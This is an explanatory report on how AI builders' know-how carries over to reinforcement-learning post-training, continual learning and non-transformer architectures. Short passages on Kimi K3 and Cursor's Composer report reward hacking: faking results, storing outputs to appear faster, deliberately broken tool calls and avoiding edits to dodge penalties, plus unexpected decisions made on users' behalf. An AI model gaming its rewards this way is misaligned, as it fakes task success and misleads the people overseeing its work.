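The team then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time. Most of these versions reached nearly the same ceiling as the full recipe and differed mainly in speed. Even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. So a builder who learns that a choice raises the ceiling in one recipe cannot assume it will do so in another.

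For their final test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. Such a forecast helps developers decide whether to continue a run, but it is much easier than the one Hoffmann and colleagues made for Chinchilla, because it extends a curve only twofold within a single run. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, and left the relation between model size and reinforcement learning for future work.

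The experiments suggest that the base model matters a great deal. The larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the computation for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey first published in 2024 and later updated, relies on the same experiments and concludes that model size has the largest effect of the four ways to scale up that they tested. In late 2025, builders could predict how a stable run would continue, but they had no equivalent of the pretraining scaling laws for planning one from scratch.

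### Training Kimi K3 as an agent

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how far the method developed after R1. DeepSeek trained R1 mostly on questions with short, checkable answers, and R1 could not use tools. Moonshot trained K3 to do long tasks on a computer.

The newsletter post *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes how Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine complete models, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding tasks) and three levels of effort. Each problem had a token limit, and a model that exceeded it received a reward of −1. Moonshot started with a high limit and gradually lowered it to produce the lower-effort models.

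It then trained a single model to reproduce the abilities of all nine. This student model generated its own attempts, and the reward for each token depended on how the student's probability for that token compared with that of the teacher model for that field and level of effort. The student therefore got a signal at every token, whereas a test suite might give only one number for hours of work. Other builders, including the K2 Team, had reached similar designs. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Kuaishou trained specialists in five kinds of work and then combined them much as Moonshot did.

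K3's practice tasks needed computers on which the model could run commands without harming anything else. Moonshot first used containers, which isolate programs but share the core of one operating system, and aggressive agents crashed them. It switched to small virtual machines and created over 51 million of them during training and evaluation. A machine may sit idle for 98 per cent of its existence while the model produces its next action, so Moonshot built software that pauses it in 133 milliseconds and resumes it in 49. The software can also copy a finished machine so a checker can examine it without changing the original. This engineering know-how is closer to running a cloud computing service than to pretraining a model.

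Moonshot designed K3's rewards on the assumption that the model would cheat. In one set of tasks, K3 had to speed up programs for AI chips, and it lost reward if it stored earlier results or used less precise arithmetic to appear faster. It received no reward for a website if the site failed to build or K3 faked the requested result. Moonshot also warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and attributes this to the training's emphasis on long, difficult tasks. Experience with chatbots that answer one question at a time would not have prepared builders for that problem.

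K3's architecture and its reinforcement learning also affected each other. Because most of K3's layers use a fixed-size memory, Moonshot could run experiments with a million tokens of context on a few hundred chips. Moonshot also decided that better reinforcement learning could not replace a larger base model. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot almost tripled the model's size because it thought open models would reach a ceiling if laboratories kept applying more advanced methods to models of about a trillion parameters.

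### How quickly other laboratories caught up

OpenAI had worked on reasoning models for a few years before it released o1, but its lead over DeepSeek lasted about four months. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, roughly equalled the December version of o1 on AIME (79.8 per cent to 79.2). It was slightly behind on competitive programming and further behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5 per cent to 75.7). Alibaba's Qwen team had previewed a reasoning model before the end of 2024 that scored 50 per cent on AIME. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024 and Anthropic released its first in February 2025, although release dates do not show when a laboratory caught up with OpenAI.

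All these laboratories already knew how to train strong language models. DeepSeek was less famous than OpenAI, but it had a base model with 671 billion parameters and had published GRPO before o1 appeared. In Tushman and Anderson's terms, the change was competence-enhancing for established builders. It let them catch up with OpenAI, since they could learn from its announcement that the approach worked instead of taking years to find out, but it did not open the field to people who had never pretrained a large model.

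This looks quite different from the case of the gas laser that Collins studied, where nobody succeeded from written sources alone. DeepSeek succeeded without a published recipe for o1. Software is easier to experiment with than a laser, and builders can see immediately from a good AIME score that they are on the right track. DeepSeek may also have had indirect help. It acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this explained its results, it trained the Qwen mathematics model mentioned above, which came out a month before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's answers. That model also improved, but still scored far below R1.

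Copying makes later dates harder to interpret. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples it had produced with R1's help, and the model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME. The same base model scored only 47.0 per cent when it was instead trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A laboratory can therefore come close to a rival's scores by training on the outputs of the rival's model, without learning how the rival achieved those scores. After January 2025 anyone could do this with R1, whose weights were public, or follow DeepSeek's description of the method. Engineering tools spread in the same way. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that the software for K3's virtual machines became public on 27 July 2026, together with the model's weights.

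How fast a company catches up may also depend on its management as well as on what its builders know. Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and has since left OpenAI, blames OpenAI for losing its lead to Google. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he thinks OpenAI made mistakes and moved too slowly, while Google made many good decisions. He also praises Anthropic for achieving so much in coding with fewer people and less computation. Tworek was vague about what OpenAI's mistakes were.

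### Whether the training adds abilities

Large-scale reinforcement learning was a harder test of transfer if it created new abilities in the models, because builders' knowledge then carried over to something quite different. If it mostly drew out abilities the models already had from pretraining, builders were still relying on a method they knew well.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues argue for the first view. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models did better when k was large. The base models could also already produce the lines of reasoning found in the trained models' answers.

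Both results can be true if training makes a model more reliable on some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 10 to 45 per cent. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, but the trained model can solve only the first.

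GRPO's formula gives a reason to expect this. A group in which every answer is wrong provides no signal, so the model can learn only when it already produces some correct answers. DeepSeek similarly explains that pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code allowed V3 to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. Yue and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, can teach a model new patterns of reasoning.

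The opposing view is that a model can reach new abilities in stages. Suppose a solution requires five steps and the base model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so training directly on the problem is almost hopeless. If training on easier problems first raises its success rate on each step to 60 per cent, it will solve the whole problem about 8 per cent of the time, which is often enough for GRPO to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar argument in reply to Yue and colleagues, claiming that training on a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Khatri and colleagues cite another experiment, ProRL, in which a small model developed solution strategies that its base model lacked after about 2,000 steps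 of training on a mixture of reasoning tasks.

The two sides also define ability differently. For Yue and colleagues, a base model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts has the solution within its range. But nobody could use that model to solve the problem without an easy way to recognize the right answer, so for users, making a very rare success common is close to adding an ability. Kaiser described a reasoning model that read a mathematics paper and improved one of its results in 17 minutes. Perhaps its base model could have produced the same argument by luck, but a mathematician would have had to find it among an enormous number of wrong ones.

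Yue and colleagues' finding still matters for the question of transfer. It fits the failure of DeepSeek's smallest models and Moonshot's decision to build a larger one, and it suggests that the early reasoning models owed much of their success to pretraining. Builders have since made greater use of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for it in o3 as in o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Kaiser would like to start reinforcement learning from weaker pretrained models. Builders who did so could rely less on pretraining, and they do not yet know how to train such a model on tasks whose results they cannot check.

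## Systems that keep learning after release

Large-scale reinforcement learning changed how builders train a model, but they still finish training before they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model can still seem to remember its users. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Claude does this by storing information from chats in a separate database and looking it up when needed. A system with continual learning would instead change its weights and keep the changes.

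### Know-how that assumes fixed weights

Evaluation depends most directly on fixed weights. Builders can test one copy of a model and apply the results to every other copy until the next version comes out. If the model learns from its users, the results soon stop applying to the copies in use. Constant retesting only partly solves this, because the model might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting better at anything else.

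Version names have the same problem. The name GPT-4-0613 refers to one set of weights, but a model that changes slightly with every conversation has no obvious point at which it becomes a new version. Debugging also gets harder. When a frozen model fails, an engineer can repeat the request and change one thing at a time. With a model that keeps learning, she needs the weights from the moment of failure, and she has to work out whether the original training or later learning caused the problem.

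Fixed weights also make models cheap to run, because a chip can load a weight from memory once and use it for many people's requests. Giving each user their own learned weights would end much of this saving. A single shared copy that learns from everyone would keep it, but each update could make the stored keys and values of shared prompts out of date, because the old weights produced them.

Much other know-how does not depend on freezing the weights. Most continual-learning methods tried on language models still begin with a large pretraining run, so builders would still need to know how to choose data, plan the run and keep thousands of chips working.

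### Catastrophic forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To see why, suppose a very small model predicts w + a on task A and w + b on task B, so the tasks share the weight w and each has one weight of its own. The right answer is 2 for A and −1 for B, and all three weights start at 0.

Training on A changes w and a equally, since they affect the error equally, and ends with w = 1 and a = 1. Training on B then starts from a prediction of w + b = 1 and lowers both weights by 1, to w = 0 and b = −1. The model now gets B right, but its answer for A has fallen from 2 to 1.

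The two tasks do not conflict, because the model would get both right with w = 0, a = 2 and b = −1. Training on both together would find a solution of this kind, but training on B alone does not, because the calculation does not include the error on A. Builders therefore like to keep old data in the mixture. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) explains that the most common way to add a lot of new data has been to discard the network and train another from scratch on old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model.

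O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured forgetting in Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model. They trained it on twenty invented facts, one after another, then asked it about the first nineteen. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when the training data for each fact repeated the same statement, and 46 per cent when the data consisted of 24 varied examples per fact.

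In a further experiment, how much the model forgot depended on the training data for later facts. After training on ten more facts, the model answered between 44 and 48 per cent of the questions about an earlier fact if the later data was varied, and 8 or 9 per cent if it was repetitive. How the team had taught the earlier fact had no clear effect. Even facts on which the model now failed every question were not completely forgotten, since it typically kept 69 per cent of the increase in log-probability that training had given to the original statement.

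Builders already knew from earlier work that restating a fact in varied ways helps a model use it, and that knowledge carried over well, but a more theoretical idea did not. In the small example, keeping B's training away from w would prevent the damage, so O'Neill and colleagues tried a method that cut the overlap between successive updates by more than half. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7 per cent with the method and 44.4 per cent without it, too small a difference to establish a benefit.

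### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is a problem even when forgetting old ones doesn't matter. Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta, including Richard Sutton, demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in August 2024. They trained networks to tell apart two of the 1,000 kinds of object in the image collection ImageNet, then another two, and so on (for example, cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses). Each task had 1,200 training images, and the tasks did not get harder over time.

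The networks classified up to 88 per cent of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. The team found this with many network designs, optimizers and learning rates.

A second experiment compared continuing to train a network with training a new one from scratch. The first network learned to recognize five kinds of object, then ten, and finally all 100. The team kept training it on the old kinds so that forgetting would not affect the result. At first it did better than a new network trained on the same images. After about 40 kinds, its earlier training began to hurt its performance, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower than the new network's.

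The problem was more severe in reinforcement learning. The team used the PPO algorithm to teach a simulated ant-like robot to walk. The robot improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, though nothing in its surroundings had changed.

Inside these networks, many units (artificial neurons) had become inactive and others had become nearly identical. A unit of the common type whose output is always zero gets no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Dohare and colleagues therefore added a step to training, and called the result continual backpropagation. The software keeps a running score u of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

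u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's current output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. From time to time, the software picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit then has no effect on the network's answers until training changes those outgoing weights. Because new units start with a score of zero, the software doesn't replace them for a while. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, it replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the handicap disappeared.

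Adam, normalization and dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, are among the builders' usual tools and normally help, but all three increased the loss of plasticity. Weight decay, another usual tool, reduced it in many cases. A builder who applied ordinary good practice to a system that never stops learning would therefore use some methods that preserve its ability to learn and others that damage it, and she couldn't distinguish them with a short test.

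It is not clear that large language models would lose plasticity in the same way. The team could not afford to test them, and in one of its experiments larger networks lost less plasticity than smaller ones. Later studies of language models have mostly been too short to tell. O'Neill and colleagues taught their model only twenty facts, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trains models through at most six stages, whereas the networks in the ImageNet experiment were trained on thousands of tasks.

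### Updating weights during use

One approach treats the text a user supplies as further training data. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, gave a transformer attention over only the latest 8,000 tokens, so it has to store anything older in its weights. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, the software updates them:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η ∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

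L is the average next-token error on block i and η is the learning rate, so this is the same kind of step that builders use in pretraining. A text of 128,000 tokens produces about 128 updates. The updates change only one feed-forward network in each of the last quarter of the layers. Each of those layers also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

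In a small test, a network pretrained in the usual way gained little from the updates. The team therefore carried out the updates during pretraining too, measured the error along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce it. Builders who adopted this method would have to change the pretraining objective.

The best result came from a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 164 billion tokens. It had a lower average error than a transformer with full attention at every length tested up to 128,000 tokens, and it was 2.7 times as fast at that length. But when the team hid a number in a text that long, the model found it 5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for full attention. The model's 8,000-token window covers about 6 per cent of such a text, so the updates apparently did not help with exact recall. General measures had been similarly misleading about MiniMax's hybrid.

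Tandon and colleagues used Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters to plan their training and compared the designs at five sizes, so scaling know-how carried over to this kind of model. Serving know-how would carry over less easily. In their 760-million-parameter model, the weights that change during use make up about 12 per cent of the total. At the same share, a model the size of K2-Horizon's largest would need about 44 billion changing weights for each user, or 88 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

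*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, describes a way to add test-time training to a finished model. Builders don't have to retrain the model from scratch because the method updates one existing matrix in each chosen feed-forward network. It improved the performance of a model with 4 billion parameters on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

Both methods normally discard their updates after each text and start the next one from the original weights. This leaves versioning intact but provides no lasting learning. Keeping the updates would bring new problems. An agent mostly reads its own output, and *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) reports that the model of Tandon and colleagues becomes unstable when it learns from text it has just written, because each text changes the weights that produce the next.

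Evaluators would also need new measurements. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separately tests whether a model learns a new fact, still knows it later, and keeps its unrelated behaviour unchanged. ROME, which edits a fact directly in the weights, made lasting changes at all 13 settings tested, but it also disturbed unrelated behaviour at every one. An evaluator who checked only whether the model had learned and remembered the fact would have approved all 13.

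### Layers that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, starts from the observation that the information stored by a transformer's attention changes with every token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. The paper fills the range between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward networks that update at different intervals, perhaps every few hundred tokens for one and every few thousand for another. The fast networks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they learned, while the slow ones keep information longer and can help restore some of what the fast ones lose.

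The team converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to this design and trained them on 15 billion more tokens. The converted models did better than the originals and two established continual learning methods on three tests of learning new categories of text, one group after another. In another test, a model had to learn two new languages, Manchu and Kalamang, in sequence. The ordinary model lost most of its gains from the study material. A version with three additional speeds did nearly as well as if it had learned each language separately.

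A related architecture called Hope also replaces attention. The team trained it from scratch with up to 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. It averaged 58.0 on common-sense and reading tests, compared with 53.4 for a transformer. After fine-tuning for the task, it also kept working on texts of up to 10 million tokens. The transformer was better at recalling details from a text, scoring 67.3 on one test compared with Hope's 41.9.

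K2-Horizon's largest pretraining run used more than 2,000 times as much computation as the largest Hope model, so the Hope results come from models far below frontier scale. Behrouz and colleagues also say they have not solved forgetting in general. They think forgetting follows from compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose some information to store more.

In their theory, an optimizer is another memory, one that stores information about gradients, and the optimizer and architecture should be designed for each other. If that is right, builders could not assume that an optimizer they know well will suit a new network.

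### Notes, long context and frequent retraining

A model can also adapt without changing its weights, by reading notes. When O'Neill and colleagues put each invented fact in the prompt, the unmodified model answered 91 per cent of the questions acceptably under their more lenient grading. None of their training methods came close to that after twenty facts, but the comparison favours notes because each prompt contained exactly the fact the question required.

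A system that learns by keeping written notes can lose what it has learned when those notes are revised. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model. One method, GEPA, rewrites the model's instructions after each stage of training. When the subject changed from tool use to finance, GEPA raised the finance score by nearly 40 per cent. Almost all of this gain vanished after the next stage, on biology, because the instructions had been rewritten, an effect much like catastrophic forgetting. A fine-tuning method that uses the model's previous version as a teacher left the model at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

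The ranking changed with the task. When models had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia, GEPA learned the most, while the same fine-tuning method damaged the model's knowledge of facts that had not changed. GRPO was the best of the weight-changing methods on this task, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the reward is mostly noise. In an email program, notes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Stronger models may well keep better notes.

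Another objection to relying on context is the money and memory it takes. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* points out that users pay to have the same documents processed again in every session. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) adds that the cache for a long text can take up more memory than the model's own weights. The memory argument is weaker now that DeepSeek and others have learned to compress the cache.

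The remaining option is to retrain often. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum post, reports that no frontier model can yet learn by updating its weights after release. The product that comes closest to this is probably Composer, a programming model from the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a retraining cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the model, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. In a live comparison, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 per cent.

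Knowledge of how models behaved in earlier reinforcement learning was useful here, because Cursor's Composer model exploited its rewards in familiar ways. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking questions to avoid risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

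Composer's weights stay fixed between releases and all its users share them, so Cursor can still test each version, name it and serve it cheaply. But if a new version came out every five hours, there would be about 1,750 a year. Automatic tests can keep up with that pace, but slow examination by experts cannot. An outside evaluator who took two weeks to test one version would finish 67 versions behind.

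### Oak Lab and the big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, reject the practice of training a model first and using it afterwards. Sutton left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies in July 2026 and called for "a thorough reworking" of deep learning (Constantin, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, 2026). In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton said that people should not need the term "continual learning", because all learning is continual.

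Their main argument is the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep updating its approximation as its circumstances change. Suppose a model with a single weight has to predict a quantity that is 2 in one town and −1 in another, with no input that identifies the town. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 1.5 in both places. A model that keeps learning will be wrong for a while after each move and then right. Forgetting the old value matters little if the model can learn quickly, so plasticity is more important to such an agent than perfect memory.

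However, a frozen model could also answer correctly if it were given a note with the town's name. The hypothesis implies that an agent needs new information, but not that the information has to go into its weights. To reach that conclusion, Sutton and Javed must also assume that some of what an agent has to learn, perhaps a new skill, will not fit into notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that changing the weights could give a model new abstractions, rather than just new information to process with its existing ones. Nobody has yet shown this clearly in a large language model. The best evidence would be an ability that a model acquires through use and that no amount of written instruction can give to a frozen copy.

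Sutton also says catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments only weakly support this claim, because they tested whether networks could learn new tasks, not whether they remembered old ones without further practice. The big world hypothesis suggests a limit to any cure, because an agent much smaller than its world cannot keep everything it learns.

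If notes and frequent retraining are enough, builders can keep most of their know-how and will mainly have to test faster and manage notes better. If Oak Lab succeeds, much less of that know-how will carry over. The lab aims for a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, while a single H100 chip can draw 700 watts. Skill in running huge clusters, cleaning web text and preparing releases would matter far less for such a system. Understanding gradient descent and reinforcement learning would still be valuable, since continual backpropagation adds only one step to the ordinary training algorithm.

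## Replacing the transformer

Oak Lab wants to change how a network learns. Other researchers would still train a model before releasing it, but would change what it predicts or how it calculates. Their best-known proposals are joint embedding prediction, diffusion language models and models that reason in hidden states. A hybrid such as Kimi K3 replaces most of the attention layers but keeps next-token prediction. Joint embedding prediction and diffusion give up next-token prediction but usually still use a transformer.

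### Joint embedding prediction

Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. He wants to build a world model, which he defines as something that enables an AI agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*).

His method, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, learns from video and other recordings by predicting a hidden part from the visible part. A model that had to predict every pixel would use much of its capacity on details such as moving leaves, which nobody can foresee and which seldom matter. JEPA predicts a compressed description instead. An encoder f turns the visible part x into a list of numbers, a second encoder f̄ does the same for the hidden part y, and a predictor g tries to get from one list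 to the other. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the target:

L = ‖g(f(x)) − f̄(y)‖

An encoder that turned every video into the same list would bring this error to zero without learning anything. To prevent this, builders usually make f̄ a slowly updated copy of f and train only f and g directly.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, has about 1.2 billion parameters and learned from over a million hours of video. To move an object, a robot's software uses the model to predict the results of many possible movements, then chooses the movement whose result should come closest to a picture of the goal. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a robot using the model moved objects it had never seen.

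LeCun does not believe that larger language models will reach human-level AI. Much depends on whether next-token prediction can produce a world model anyway, and Transformer describes mixed evidence. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network developed an internal representation of the board and used it to play. But a transformer that gave almost flawless driving directions for New York had an internal map full of nonsensical routes.

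If LeCun is right, builders would still keep a good deal of what they know. V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer, so their knowledge of components would remain useful, as would their skill at running large clusters. Their knowledge of scaling would carry over less well. Next-token error is comparable across models with the same vocabulary and test text, but each JEPA model predicts descriptions that it makes itself, and one model can have a lower error than another because its descriptions leave more out. Builders would have to fit their scaling curves to performance on tasks instead. What they know about how chatbots behave would be of little use with a model that produces no text.

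Builders would also have little evidence on which to base forecasts. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The best data for them, first-person video of ordinary tasks, is much harder to get than text, and some companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

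### Diffusion language models

To train a diffusion language model, builders typically hide a random share of the tokens in a text and have the network predict them from the words on both sides. The finished model starts an answer with every position hidden. If it fills in 20 positions at each pass, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 passes, whereas an ordinary model needs 1,000. Each pass involves more arithmetic. But a chip that generates one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for weights from memory, so fewer passes usually mean a faster answer.

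Filling in several words at once can cause mistakes. Suppose two hidden words should be either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. A model that picks each word independently will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Filling in fewer words per pass makes these errors rarer but slows generation.

Inception released a commercial diffusion model, Mercury 3, in October 2026. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) gives its speed as more than 1,000 tokens a second. In an interview for *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026), Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, compared it with Luna and Haiku, which are among the smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Diffusion models are therefore good enough to sell but do not match the strongest models. One of the largest openly documented examples, Ant Group's LLaDA2.0 from late 2025, has 100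 billion parameters in total. Its builders made it by converting an ordinary language model that they had already pretrained.

That conversion is good evidence of carry-over, because even the old weights remained useful. Almost everything builders know about components, pretraining data and clusters would still apply after a switch to diffusion, and they could test the finished model with the same questions. Less of their knowledge of serving and reinforcement learning would carry over. An ordinary model can store the keys and values of earlier tokens because later tokens never change them. In a diffusion model that reads in both directions, each newly filled position can change the keys and values at all the others, so engineers need a different way to cache.

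GRPO adjusts a model using the probability of a whole answer, which is harder to calculate for a diffusion model. For an ordinary model, it is the product of the token probabilities. A diffusion model can fill in ten positions in about 3.6 million different orders, so builders have to approximate the probability.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A model like DeepSeek's R1 reasons by writing tokens and reading them back. Its last layers can return their results to its first layer only through the token it chose. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 250,000 conveys at most 18 bits, while a hidden state, the list of numbers a layer outputs, takes up about 98,000 bits if it has 6,144 numbers of 16 bits each. A model that reasons in hidden states puts that list through its layers again, often many times, and turns only the result into an answer. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the company Pathway,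 argues in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) that written reasoning is an awkward addition to an architecture poorly suited to dealing with time.

Pathway's alternative is the Dragon Hatchling, or BDH, which Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, modelled loosely on the brain. It consists of many artificial neurons, of which typically only about 5 per cent are active for any one token. Training sets some of the connections permanently. Others form a memory σ that changes as the model reads. Apart from a factor that adjusts older entries for their position, the change at token t is

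σₜ = σₜ₋₁ + yₜ xₜᵀ

Here x and y are lists of the neurons' activity at two points in a layer. If one neuron has an activity of 0.5 in y and another has 0.8 in x, the connection between them grows by 0.4, and activity in one will later help activate the other. This is linear attention, but it doesn't correct old entries as Kimi Delta Attention does.

Kosowski and colleagues compared BDH with GPT-2-style transformers at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. BDH did about as well or better on language and translation with the same number of parameters and the same data. But it may need more computation, because all its layers share one set of weights. A ten-layer model may use each parameter ten times per token, so unless the software can skip inactive neurons, it needs up to ten times the arithmetic of a transformer of the same size. GPT-2 also lacks many of the improvements in current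 transformers.

A later model, BDH-CQ, applies the idea to reasoning. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few examples show how to transform a coloured grid and the model has to transform another grid in the same way. The model reads the examples into a memory S and encodes the new grid as a hidden state H₀. It then repeats one calculation R times before it produces the answer:

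Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters, solved 118 of 400 tasks (29.5 per cent) with two attempts at each. Each task took 0.85 seconds on an H200 chip and cost about $0.0007. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting scored 34.2 per cent at about 11 times the cost. However, Luna is a general-purpose model, while Pathway trained BDH-CQ on puzzles of this kind.

In further tests with new puzzles, Engdahl and colleagues gave the model examples of sorting two to four coloured bars by length, then asked it to sort more. It was almost always right with five bars, but it was right in only 8 of 24 cases with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate test with eight bars, adding one eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The model had therefore failed partly because it could not extend the rule to more bars and partly because it could not sort that many reliably.

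The published comparison of BDH with transformers on language stops at 1 billion parameters. Pathway (2026) reports early pretraining experiments with BDH at up to 600 billion parameters, but only in a single sentence of an announcement, which is much weaker evidence than a published curve. Outside Pathway, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model in 2025 that repeats a block of its layers before producing each token.

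BDH would make most expertise in softmax attention obsolete, though it reuses normalization and can use rotary positions. Builders could still fit scaling curves and run BDH on their existing clusters. They would have to revise their rule of six operations per parameter per token, to about sixty for a ten-layer model that used every weight in every layer. BDH's memory has a fixed size, so they would not need most of their techniques for shrinking a cache.

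Behavioural knowledge about reasoning would be harder to use, because builders often diagnose a reasoning model by reading what it wrote. GRPO also adjusts token probabilities, and hidden reasoning steps contain no tokens. Builders could still reward the final answer, but they would need another way to assign credit to the steps that led to it.

### Why the transformer is hard to displace

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers knew the main method for training them by the 1980s, but deep networks became practical only when people adapted graphics chips, designed for video games, to run them. Transformers suit these chips better than traditional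 recurrent networks do. A recurrent network has to process a training text one token after another, while a transformer processes all the positions together in large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do very fast. Chip designers and programmers have since spent years making transformers faster still.

The need to run well on graphics chips also shaped the Dragon Hatchling. In its original form, each neuron communicates with others over individual connections. A model with 32,768 neurons has more than a billion possible connections, and graphics chips handle a scattered selection of them badly. Kosowski and colleagues therefore wrote a second version with three matrices of about 8.4 million numbers each, and used it for all their experiments. Unlike the original, this version cannot learn which connections should be able to change. Present chips make it hard to test whether the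 original design is better.

Some tools would help almost any architecture that might replace the transformer. For example, programmers developed containers and cluster management for cloud computing, and the same software later helped people train neural networks. Other tools are designed closely around the transformer, such as the programs that calculate attention quickly and the ones that manage its cache. A laboratory that switched would have to replace these before it could compare the two architectures fairly, because without them the new one would run slower than it could.

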